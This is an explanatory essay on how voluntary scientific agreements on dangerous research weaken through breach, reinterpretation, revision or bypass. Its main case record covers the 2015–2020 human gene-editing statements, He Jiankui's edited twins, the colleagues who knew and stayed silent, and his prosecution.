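# Why voluntary scientific agreements on dangerous research lose force over time

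## What scientific consensus statements are and how they lose force

A scientific consensus statement is a public text in which researchers or their organisations say what research people should not do, or under what conditions they may do it. Sometimes they also declare a voluntary moratorium, which is an agreed pause, not required by law, on a kind of research. Biologists wrote such statements about recombinant DNA in the 1970s and about editing human embryos from 2015, and AI researchers have since written their own. Some of these agreements have held, but others have lost much of their force, a few of them without any change in wording.

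In December 2015, David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist and former president of Caltech, chaired the committee of an international summit in Washington. The committee's closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until certain conditions held. In November 2018, at the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui described editing embryos that became twin girls. Baltimore spoke immediately afterwards and said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

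Baltimore later reviewed the episode with Robin Lovell-Badge, a British developmental biologist who sat on both committees, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*. They concede that the 2015 principles did not stop a rogue scientist, but write that they know of no further attempt since. As far as anybody knows, he is the only scientist the principles failed to stop. Distance does not explain the failure, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the 2015 summit.

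Not all of Baltimore's colleagues accepted his verdict. He spoke only for himself, according to *The Scandal and the Summit* by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, and the committee's official statement the next day did not repeat the charge. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped organise the summit, disagreed with him in WJCT's *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium*: "I think the failure was his, not the failure of the scientific community." Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of a consensus statement. One pregnancy is enough to show that the statement failed if it was meant to stop everybody, but mostly reflects on the violator if the statement was meant to tell the great majority of researchers which work is unacceptable.

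The gene-editing statements depend on a distinction between two uses of the same tools. Somatic genome editing changes the DNA of body cells, such as the blood cells of someone with sickle-cell anaemia, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing, which the summit committees called "germline editing", changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Somatic treatments are already in clinical use, but patients who receive them can still pass the disease-causing mutation to their children, as KSL pointed out in *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. Editing an embryo in a dish with no plan to implant it is research, not heritable editing, and the 2015 committee wanted that research to go ahead.

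### Four kinds of text

People use "moratorium", "guideline" and "consensus" loosely, and it helps to ask of each document what its authors want and from whom.

In the 2015 statement, the committee judged it irresponsible for anyone, anywhere, to try heritable editing until the safety and efficacy questions had answers and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Even then, any attempt was to proceed only under regulatory oversight. The statement didn't require committee members to stop any experiments, and no one outside the committee signed it. This makes such a text easy to produce, but it also leaves no list of people who gave their word. The statement relies instead on reputation, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge stress that the committees did not use the word "irresponsible" lightly.

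Signers give up more when they impose a pause on themselves. The standard example is *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Its eleven signers announced that they were "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment and urged scientists throughout the world to join them. Several of them worked on related experiments, which the letter cites, so they were giving up work within their reach. The pause would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. But those who impose a pause on themselves can also lift it, as the political scientist Barbara Prainsack pointed out in Science Media Center Germany's *Globales Moratorium für Keimbahneingriffe mittels Genome Editing*, a collection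 of expert comments from 2019. Her example was the British insurers who agreed to make little use of customers' genetic test results but could withdraw from that agreement whenever they liked.

A funder can make a guideline binding by making compliance a condition of its grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, does this with its safety rules for recombinant DNA work. Institutions can choose whether to take NIH money, but under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, one that takes it for such work must apply the rules to all its projects of that kind, including those funded by others. It must also keep a standing biosafety committee to review the experiments. If it fails to comply, NIH can suspend or end its awards, or require projects to get NIH approval in advance. In a summary of its draft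 replacement for these rules, NIH (2026) proposed to keep them a "term and condition of award" and extend them to unmodified agents that cause human disease. A funder can also refuse to fund some research altogether. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a newer federal policy that prohibits two broad categories of high-risk research, including "dangerous gain-of-function" work, in which experimenters could make a pathogen more harmful.

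Finally, scientists can ask governments to do what they cannot do themselves. In March 2019 a group that included Paul Berg of the 1974 letter and pioneers of CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool, proposed in *Nature* that nations commit to allowing no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period. After that, each nation could decide on particular uses, subject to conditions. The experts whom Science Media Center Germany consulted mostly welcomed the idea but questioned how it would work. Jochen Taupitz, a specialist in medical law, doubted that a government could declare a ban where no statute provided for one. Christiane Woopen, who then chaired the European Group on Ethics, noted that the proposal contained no consequences for individual scientists who ignored it. Prainsack thought the word "voluntary" misleading, because a moratorium that a state chooses to enact as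 law binds the scientists who work there.

Real documents mix these kinds. The 1974 letter contains a pause, a request that the director of NIH consider an advisory committee to write guidelines, and a call for an international meeting. One of these clauses can lose force while another gains it.

### Four ways of losing force

Suppose twenty laboratories publicly agree to keep insects carrying a self-spreading gene in sealed cages until an independent panel has assessed the danger of releasing them. The agreement can weaken in four ways.

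- Breach: someone covered by the agreement does what it rules out. One of the twenty laboratories quietly releases its insects on a small island.
- Reinterpretation: the text stays the same, but people read it as allowing more than before. A laboratory moves its insects into a netted orchard and calls the netting a sealed cage.
- Revision: the authors change the text, for good or bad reasons. The twenty laboratories meet again and vote to permit releases on islands.
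- Bypass: someone the agreement does not reach does the work. A pest-control firm that never signed releases insects of its own.

How to tell a breach from a bypass depends on the kind of text. If scientists signed a pause, their signatures show who agreed to it. A statement that judges research irresponsible has no signatures, so someone who goes ahead with the research can say he broke no promise. But He Jiankui worked at a university, belonged to the research community that the 2015 committee addressed, and had an invitation to its next summit. His actions seem to be a breach rather than a bypass, though a weaker breach than if he had signed.

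### Erosion or justified revision

An agreement can come to permit more over time for good reason. The 2015 committee wrote that the clinical use of germline editing "should be revisited on a regular basis". Berg and colleagues admitted in 1974 that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay, or perhaps end, some worthwhile experiments. With so little known, a permanent rule would have been odd.

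Relaxing an agreement is a justified revision if somebody had first learned something new about the risk, and erosion if only the ability to do the work and the rewards for doing it had grown. In the insect example, a vote to allow island releases is justified if the panel finds that the gene dies out within a few generations. If the only changes are that breeding the insects has become cheap and fruit growers are offering contracts, the same vote is erosion, even if the laboratories conducted it properly.

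In practice, new ability and new evidence about risk can arrive together. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still called clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible, but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward trials, meaning the standards and steps that would lead from the laboratory to patients. It cited three years of progress. Newer techniques were more precise and produced far fewer off-target events, which are unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome. This evidence partly supports the revision, but the committee also wrote that the risks "remain difficult to evaluate", and that an edit might still reach only some of an embryo's cells.

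The other condition from 2015, "broad societal consensus", is not among the criteria that the committee listed in 2018, which include "attention to societal effects" instead. The committee reported no new finding about what the public would accept, and remarked only that acceptability would probably vary between jurisdictions. Dropping the condition may have been realistic if a worldwide consensus was never going to arrive, but the same argument could have been made in 2015. Nothing had been learned in between, so by the test this part of the change looks like erosion.

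Two further difficulties recurred in 2026. First, a better technique is evidence about risk only as far as someone has measured the hazards that the agreement addressed. *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (Dattaro, 2026) describes American scientists using a more precise method to edit embryos not meant for pregnancies, and the useful question is what they found out about stray and incomplete edits. Second, the evidence may come from people who stand to gain. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York startup that aims to prove that the benefits of its embryo-editing technology outweigh the risks. Its data could be perfectly good, but when the reward comes first and funds the evidence, whether a revision is justified depends on who checked the results and not on the order of events alone.

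### Who could stop a breach

An enforcement gap exists when nobody has both the duty and the power to detect and punish a breach. After the Hong Kong summit, a Los Angeles Times columnist (2018) wrote that science has no real way to enforce a consensus against doing something that people are able to do. The gap can exist even where there are rules. Charo told reporters that some existing rules should have prevented what He Jiankui did (Medical Xpress, 2018). Baltimore, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, blamed "a lack of transparency", which is a problem of detection. Punishment deters little if nobody with the power to punish finds out in time. The 2018 summit committee asked for "enforceable standards of professional behavior", but it had no means of enforcing them itself.

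An outsider is a person or body able to do the work but beyond the reach of the agreement's authors and their penalties. Embryo-editing companies are the obvious candidates today, if they turn out to be able to do it. Undark (2026) named three startups that hope to develop the technology and potentially use it in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie went on to start Origin Genomics. A company can be an outsider to the scientists' agreement and still be subject to the law, and the title of Stein's report states that making gene-edited babies is illegal.

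A gatekeeper is a funder, journal, regulator or supplier whose consent the research needs. Gatekeepers can close part of the enforcement gap without anyone having to police researchers worldwide. For example, NIH does not need to persuade each biologist at a university that depends on its grants, because the university could lose them. But a company that has never taken an NIH grant can ignore that threat.

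### What the evidence can show

Historical records, such as dated statements and participants' accounts, are good evidence of what people agreed to and the order of events afterwards. They are poor evidence of causes, because nobody can rerun the years after 2015 without the summit statement. A theoretical model can show that restraint must unravel under given assumptions, but not how often a field of science meets them. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for example by letting some groups punish cheats and others not, but the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. Measurements of compliance give an actual rate, but only for rules where somebody can look up whether people obeyed. AI companies' published commitments can be compared closely from one version to the next, but they cover only a few years.

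All of this evidence suffers from a selection problem, because breaches make news while restraint that holds is hard to see. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because they remember failures of arms control better than technologies that were proposed but never built. His examples include the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. These were decisions by governments, not agreements among scientists, but the bias in what people remember should be much the same.

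Maas also warned that the motives for restraint are easy to misread. People may have held back because a project looked unworkable or too expensive, or because of infighting, rather than because of any norm. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, who helped write the gene-editing statements, are "reluctant to credit the summit statements" for the absence of further attempts. They have reason to be, since many countries already had legal or regulatory bans on germline modification in 2015.

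There is also a less noticed bias in the other direction, because a breach that stays secret looks the same as restraint. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 pause as "universally observed", but Berg and colleagues had set up no inspections, so the description presumably means that nobody had come across an exception. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge say they have no capacity for global monitoring. The world knows about He's twins because the news came out, and a clinic that did the same thing secretly would be counted as complying with the agreement.

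## Case record: the gene-editing statements and the He Jiankui births, 2015–2018

From 1985 NIH had a one-sentence policy on inherited genetic changes, which three members of a working group drafted over lunch. Under its later wording, the agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, traced the sentence through successive editions of the guidelines and found almost no change until the committee's role ended in 2019. NIH could enforce the policy through its funding, but privately funded researchers could ignore it. The policy was also easy to obey, because for most of that time nobody had a practical way to edit a human embryo. CRISPR provided one after 2012, and within three years scientists were writing new statements.

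### Two calls in March 2015

By early 2015 there were rumours that somebody had already edited human embryos in a laboratory. Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015) responded in *Don’t edit the human germ line*, a comment in *Nature*, that "scientists should agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells". They proposed a voluntary moratorium, and Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported that they wanted it to cover research as well as pregnancies. Their main technical worry was mosaicism, in which some of the child's cells carry the change and others do not. This can happen if the editing tool cuts only one of the two copies of a gene, or if the embryo starts dividing before the edit is complete. Nobody could fully test for it before birth. They also disclosed an interest of their own, since they all worked on somatic editing and feared that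 a public outcry over embryos would damage that field.

A week later, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) took a different position in *A Prudent Path Forward*, published in *Science*. They wanted to "strongly discourage" clinical use while scientific and governmental organisations discussed the implications, but they wanted laboratory research to continue. The delay would allow "pathways to responsible uses of this technology, if any, to be identified". Most of the eighteen authors had met in Napa, California, that January, and several had disclosed stakes in CRISPR companies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* called the tone "more permissive" than that of the *Nature* comment, which seems right. Lanphier's group had asked for a stop until others made a "truly compelling case" for starting again, whereas Baltimore's group wanted people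 to use the delay to look for acceptable uses, while accepting that there might be none.

The request not to edit human embryos at all was the first to fail. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of CRISPR editing in human embryos. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) reports that leading Western journals had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds, and that an obscure English-language journal in Beijing published it. Journals can act as gatekeepers only if nearly all of them refuse to publish such work.

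In December the committee of the Washington summit agreed with the *Science* group on research, but its statement, published by the National Academies, added that the modified cells "should not be used to establish a pregnancy". A footnote defined clinical use to include clinical research, so nobody could excuse a first pregnancy as a trial. This drew a clear line between laboratory work and pregnancy, but a researcher could acquire nearly all the skills needed to cross it without doing anything the committee disapproved of.

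### What became of "broad societal consensus"

The 2015 committee required both of its conditions, safety and "broad societal consensus", to be met. At least on paper, this gave people outside science a veto, however safe the technique became. But the committee did not say whose agreement counted, how to measure it, or who would declare that it had been reached.

Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies, co-chaired by Charo, published a much longer text, *Human Genome Editing* (2017). It concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted", but only after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The public's role appears in the ninth of its ten criteria, which calls for continued reassessment of benefits and risks "with broad ongoing participation and input by the public". Input is much weaker than consent, since a regulator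 can hear every objection, approve the trial anyway and still meet the criterion. The American Society of Human Genetics, whose working group deliberated over roughly the same period, also settled on a public process "to solicit and incorporate stakeholder input".

The academies announced the change of direction openly, in a press release titled *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (National Academies, 2017). Richard Hynes, a cancer biologist at MIT and an author of the report, said in Relias Media's *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible* that people had always assumed "we wouldn't do that". He explained that his committee had not said heritable editing should happen now, but had not ruled it out permanently.

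In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, published *Genome Editing and Human Reproduction*. Under its two principles, an edit must be intended to secure the welfare of the person who may be born, and must not "produce or exacerbate social division" or disadvantage groups in society. Unlike the American criteria, neither principle limits editing to serious disease. The council wanted "broad and inclusive societal debate", which again is less than agreement.

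Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had sat on the 2015 committee, reviewed these texts in *Human Genome Editing: Our Future Belongs to All of Us* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019). She found that the Hong Kong statement of November 2018, which called for a "translational pathway", was consistent with the 2017 report but not with the 2015 statement. A few weeks later, the presidents of the two US academies and the Chinese academy wrote in *Science* that society as a whole should be part of a broad agreement. Baylis took this to mean agreement on the criteria for going ahead, and no longer on whether to go ahead.

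Charo replied that some critics had "weaponized" the language of consensus to demand an indefinite moratorium, without saying whether consensus would take a majority, a poll or a vote. She thought a global consensus "simply impossible". Baylis answered that she meant neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of working towards agreement mattered most. Charo is right that a condition does not work if nobody can tell when it has been met, and Baylis's answer does not explain how to tell. But this was a reason to define the condition, or to withdraw it publicly and explain why, and neither happened. Different committees, with overlapping members and mostly the same sponsors, wrote new texts, and nobody formally amended the 2015 statement. So when the news about He Jiankui broke, both Baltimore and Feng Zhang, one of the developers of CRISPR, criticised him by quoting the consensus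 condition, which the 2017 report had already replaced with public input.

### He Jiankui's project

The fullest account is Cohen's (2019) *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, an investigation for *Science*. He Jiankui was born in 1984 to a farming family in Hunan province and studied physics in Hefei. He took a doctorate in biophysics with Michael Deem at Rice University, then worked with Stephen Quake at Stanford. In 2012 he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. With a reported $6 million from the Peacock Plan, a Shenzhen programme to bring researchers home, he founded Direct Genomics to commercialise a DNA sequencing method that Quake had invented. He was not a physician and had published little or nothing on gene editing.

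In January 2017 Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had published the first paper on CRISPR as a gene editor, invited He Jiankui to a small meeting in California on the ethics of the technology. He described editing CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in mice, monkeys and non-viable human embryos. He told the audience that creating gene-edited humans before the safety problems were solved would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen, for permission to create gene-edited humans.

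The application claimed that the babies would be resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. Seven people signed their approval. The committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, was an administrator at the hospital and had once been a director of Direct Genomics. After the scandal, the hospital said that the committee had never met to review the application and that it suspected the signatures were forged. Chinese investigators also accused He Jiankui of forging documents but released no evidence, so it is still unclear whether a weak committee approved the experiment or no committee did.

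He recruited couples through Baihualin, a Beijing AIDS advocacy group. Eight couples enrolled, each with a husband whose HIV was controlled by drugs and a wife who did not have HIV. The first two couples came to the university on 10 June 2017 for a fifty-minute consent meeting. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, the consent form ran to 23 pages of very technical language and did not discuss off-target effects. Participants also stood to receive fertility treatment, care and allowances worth about $40,000. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* suggests that this sum could have clouded their judgment of the risks.

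The medical case for editing the embryos was weak. The team washed the sperm to remove HIV, a standard and reliable procedure, so the fathers were not going to infect the children. Editing could only protect the children against infection later in life, which most people can avoid by other means. In *Gene-edited babies*, Wang and Yang (2019), two gene-editing researchers in China, reviewed the data He Jiankui presented in Hong Kong and found the science "very poor and superficial".

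Some people, mostly of European descent, carry a natural version of CCR5 that is missing 32 DNA letters. Those with two copies of this version resist most HIV strains and are generally healthy. He Jiankui did not reproduce it. His method cut the gene and let the cell repair the break, which tends to add or remove a few letters at random, and his slides showed no experiment aimed at making the natural deletion. One twin, whom he called Lulu, had one normal copy of the gene and one copy missing 15 letters. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so losing 15 letters removes five of the protein's building blocks and leaves the rest intact, which may not disable the protein. Even if it did, her normal copy meant she was not protected from HIV. The other twin, Nana, had changes in both copies, but neither matched the natural version, and nobody knew what they would do in a person.

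His checks were also too weak to support his claim that the edits were safe. In 12 of the 19 edited embryos he tested, some copies of the gene were still unedited. He tested a few cells from each embryo, which cannot rule out mosaicism because the remaining cells may differ from the ones he removed. For one of his off-target tests, he grew one cell line from one edited embryo. Wang and Yang point out that such cells pick up mutations as they grow, so he needed several lines, including some from unedited embryos, to tell which mutations the editing had caused.

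The first transfer of an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 another woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to the twins that October. He Jiankui had already asked a consultant, in August 2017, to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company to be based in China or Thailand. A year after that request, he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had produced a baby with DNA from three people.

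He Jiankui planned to announce the births a month or two after the Hong Kong summit, together with a published paper. But he entered the trial in China's official registry only in November 2018, after the twins were born, and the reporter Antonio Regalado found it there. *MIT Technology Review* published the story just before the summit opened. Regalado had no help from any of the people who had known about the trial for months.

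### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not on the list, told Cohen that He "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". The table gives the best-documented cases, as Cohen reports them.

| Person | What they knew | What they did |
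|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, his doctoral supervisor | Attended the consent meeting in June 2017 | Told the Associated Press that the participants understood the risks; his lawyers later said he had not met the parents of any edited child |
| Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged proper ethical review; replied to news of the pregnancy, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" |
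| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics and sounded out investors |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | The wish to do it, but not that it was under way | Tried to dissuade him in several conversations |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford physician and an author of the 2017 report | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved it | Spent up to 45 minutes telling him why it was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him |
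| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected in writing and asked not to be "kept in the loop" |
| Pei Duanqing, an author of the 2017 report | The implanted embryos, a few months before the summit, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticised it, according to the same sources; declined to comment to Cohen |

Most of these people disapproved, and some told him so bluntly, but all of them kept it private. Mello even remained an adviser to the company, according to emails that Choi and Marchione obtained through a public records request (*American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, 2019).

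According to the National Academies' proceedings, *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019), the organising committee did not know of any attempt to start a pregnancy when it invited He Jiankui to speak. But Porteus and Pei both sat on that committee. Porteus believed he had talked He Jiankui out of the attempt, so he may have thought there was nothing to tell. If Cohen's sources are right, Pei knew about the implanted embryos before the summit opened.

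Nobody who knew of He Jiankui's work reported it. In *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019), those who had spoken publicly said they had felt uneasy but were unsure of his intentions. An ethics approval must have added to the doubt, because colleagues who hear that a hospital committee has reviewed a trial can easily assume that someone is already dealing with any concerns. William Hurlbut told Cohen that "people weren't clear what to do".

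They had good reason to be unclear. The 2015 statement set out what researchers must not do, but it gave no guidance for those who learned that someone else was doing it, and it named no office to receive reports. Stanford had no authority over a professor in Shenzhen. An American scientist who wanted to warn the Chinese authorities would have had to guess which ministry, hospital or university to write to, and whether the people there already knew. Church was convinced that the Chinese government already knew. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to fill this gap in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*.

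A report might have come in time to prevent one or both pregnancies. The twins were born in October 2018, so the first pregnancy must have begun around the time of He Jiankui's January conversation with Porteus, or soon afterwards. The second pregnancy with an edited embryo, which He disclosed in Hong Kong, was still in progress in late November, so it cannot have begun much before March. It is unclear whether the Chinese authorities would have acted on a letter from California.

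### The 2017 report as a green light

Critics have accused the US academies of giving He Jiankui his justification, and he did use their report that way. In his ethics application, he told the reviewers that the academies had just "for the first time" approved the idea of editing human embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* When Charo asked him at a dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles in the 2017 and Nuffield reports, he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," according to Cohen. *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) reported that he repeated the claim to the summit.

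The claim fails almost all of the ten criteria. The first requires that there be no reasonable alternative, but He Jiankui's own team used one, sperm washing. Another restricts editing to genes that cause or strongly predispose people to a disease, but the normal form of CCR5 is a healthy gene that nearly everyone in China carries. The next requires that the edited gene match a version already prevalent in the population and associated with ordinary health, but both twins had versions produced by the experiment. The committee also wanted credible preclinical data, rigorous oversight and as much transparency as patients' privacy allows. He Jiankui spoke of long-term follow-up, but Wang and Yang found no details of who would pay for it.

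He Jiankui's best case for having met the committee's criteria rests on the one about preventing "a serious disease or condition". HIV infection is serious, and the committee did not explicitly say whether protecting a healthy child against a future infection counts. It admitted that terms such as "serious disease" and "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague", and expected different societies to interpret them differently. This flexibility was deliberate and had a respectable purpose, but the committee assumed that a regulator would do the interpreting. He Jiankui instead reinterpreted the criterion himself, crudely, to cover a breach.

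The report probably did not give him the idea either. He was already presenting experiments on CCR5 in animals and human embryos at the January meeting, before the academies released the report on 14 February 2017 and he filed his application three weeks later. Charo asked whether anyone could believe that he would have stopped "simply because our committee had advocated a moratorium". He might not have, but he evidently thought the report would help to persuade an ethics committee, and he could not have cited a moratorium for that purpose. *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2018) disputed his reading of the report but still said that the experts had "left the door too open". Robin Lovell-Badge partly conceded the latter point when he told Scientific American that the 2017 report "was focused on principles" and that a new commission should work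 on practical details.

### The summit in Hong Kong

The organisers had invited He Jiankui because of his earlier work. When the news broke, they kept him on the programme but gave him a separate slot. He spoke for about twenty minutes on 28 November 2018 and took questions for another forty. He apologised that the news had leaked before he could publish. The audience asked about the consent process, the secrecy, other ways to prevent HIV and the source of his funding. More than a hundred Chinese scientists had already signed a declaration calling the research "crazy", and his university said it had known nothing about the work.

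In its closing statement, published by the National Academies, the organising committee called the procedure irresponsible and inconsistent with "international norms". It cited an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect the research subjects and a lack of transparency. The committee asked for an independent assessment of the claims. In the same statement, it called for a pathway towards clinical trials.

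The pairing looked absurd to critics. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University and the son of William Hurlbut, made much the same objection to the academy presidents' follow-up editorial in December. In an email to Michigan Public (2018), he asked why one person's crossing of a line should make it urgent to agree "how that line should be crossed next time." Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society called the editorial an effort to turn a reckless experiment into a green light.

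George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, gave the organisers' argument at the summit. He thought the risks and benefits were still too unclear for trials, but that if the open questions could be answered, a rigorous pathway might be essential to prevent irresponsible practice. A researcher who is told only "not yet" may decide for himself when the time has come, whereas with detailed standards he and everyone else could see how far short he falls. He Jiankui's case gives this argument some support, because he exploited vague criteria. But he also broke the precise ones, so it is not clear that more precision would have stopped him.

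### Chinese rules and the sentence

In 2018, China had relevant rules dating from 2003. A Ministry of Health technical standard forbade clinics to manipulate the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, and guidelines on stem-cell research barred researchers from implanting embryos they had used in experiments. Both were ministry documents that were not backed by an act of the legislature. This probably explains why the Associated Press, in *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies*, could report that China outlawed human cloning "but not specifically gene editing". At the Hong Kong summit, Renzong Qiu, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the lack of penalties for violations was a particular problem in Chinese governance.

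The prosecutors therefore had to use another law. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui on 30 December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for "Illegal Medical Practice". One co-defendant received two years and a fine of one million yuan, and another received eighteen months, with two years' probation, and a fine of half a million. The court noted that none of the three had a licence to practise medicine. A licensed fertility doctor who made the same edits would also have broken the ministry's standard, but would have been harder to convict of this crime. China has since tightened its law.

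The Chinese state punished He Jiankui, and the scientists' statements had little to do with it. The prospect of punishment could not have deterred him much beforehand, because in 2017 there was no penalty written for this offence. Most of the people who had known about the work and kept quiet faced no formal consequences. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut without publishing details of its review, while Rice was still investigating Deem in August 2019.

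### Whether before how

Benjamin Hurlbut objected to more than the timing of the statements. In *Human genome editing: ask whether, not how* (2019), he warned that the scientific community's response to the twins should not pre-empt a broader discussion across society. He had developed much of the argument with Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard. In 2018 they had proposed a global observatory for gene editing that would bring together people with very different perspectives rather than leave scientists to frame the questions.

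In their view, a small group led by scientists meets, declares the technical problems to be the urgent ones, and sets conditions for going ahead. By the time anyone asks the public, the only question left is which conditions to adopt. Hurlbut traces this habit to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to resume work on recombinant DNA. He also thinks permissive rules for basic research help settle whether to go ahead, because researchers can keep insisting that their laboratory work has nothing to do with its clinical use. He told MIT Technology Review that it is "a short step" from developing a reproductive technique to using it to produce children. Doudna, on the other side of the debate, similarly said she thought germline editing became inevitable in 2015, when somebody first used CRISPR on human embryos.

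The texts support much of Hurlbut's argument. Between 2015 and 2018, the statements stopped treating society's support for heritable editing as a condition and began treating it as a topic for consultation. It is harder to accept Hurlbut's further claim that the 2017 report "contributed to" what He Jiankui did. Hynes called it "straining the facts" to say that the report gave He Jiankui any licence, and the report's criteria support Hynes. The report did give him a respectable source to cite, but nobody knows how much that mattered to the people who signed his application, if they did sign it.

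*Gene Editing: How Can You Ask “whether” if You Don’t Know “how”?* (2021), in the *Hastings Center Report*, offers a philosophical reply. It argues that questions about how to edit responsibly come first in an important sense, because nobody can judge whether a practice is desirable without a model of what it would look like. This is a fair point, since people asked whether they approve of "gene editing" may have anything in mind, from preventing a fatal childhood disease to choosing a taller son. But it does not justify dropping the second condition, because a committee could have described the most responsible trial it could imagine and then asked whether people wanted it.

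The organisers' own defence of the 2015 statement is more modest. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that it gave them "a guidepost" in Hong Kong. They met He Jiankui, compared his work with the statement's conditions, and could say publicly within days that he had acted irresponsibly. Without an agreed text, they would have had to argue about the standard and the case at the same time, in front of nearly a hundred reporters and photographers. The statement was useful in this way even though it had not prevented the births.

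Yet the committee's final verdict applied only half of the standard. The four flaws it listed did not include the absence of societal consensus. He Jiankui had reversed the order that this condition required. The twins were already born when he told the Associated Press, "Society will decide what to do next," as reported in *Gene-edited babies in China*. A researcher with a serious inherited disease to prevent, a sound protocol, proper consent and an open registry entry would have avoided all four flaws, even without asking anyone outside medicine whether to proceed.

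## Case record: heritable gene editing since 2018

Three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, all from He Jiankui's project. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* still counted only those three in April 2026. After the births, governments tightened the law on heritable editing, and scientific committees set out more detailed conditions for any further attempt. In 2025, several companies announced that they wanted to edit embryos, and some wanted the rules changed.

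### The moratorium call and the two committees

In March 2019, a group of eighteen from seven countries, led by Eric Lander of the Broad Institute, called for a moratorium in *Nature* and suggested that it last about five years. After that, a nation that wanted to allow a particular use would give public notice, discuss the plan with other countries for perhaps two years, and decide for itself whether its people broadly agreed. This would have met much of Charo's complaint about consensus, because no country would have needed worldwide agreement. Jennifer Doudna did not sign. She preferred strict regulation and thought a moratorium offered no path towards responsible use. Governments never made the joint commitment the group asked for.

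The US academies and the Royal Society set up an international commission instead. *One Year After Hong Kong Summit, Developments in Human Genome Editing* (Galvin, 2019) described the commission's job as identifying the requirements for clinical use, which could become a pathway "if society concludes" that such uses are acceptable. The commission therefore worked on how to proceed and left others to decide whether to proceed. Benjamin Hurlbut had warned against working in that order.

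The commission's September 2020 report was nevertheless stricter than the academies' 2017 report. The commission concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, and that no existing method met this standard. One obstacle was mosaicism. According to Undark, the commission found it "difficult to envision" a way to learn, before implantation, whether all of an embryo's cells carried the right edit.

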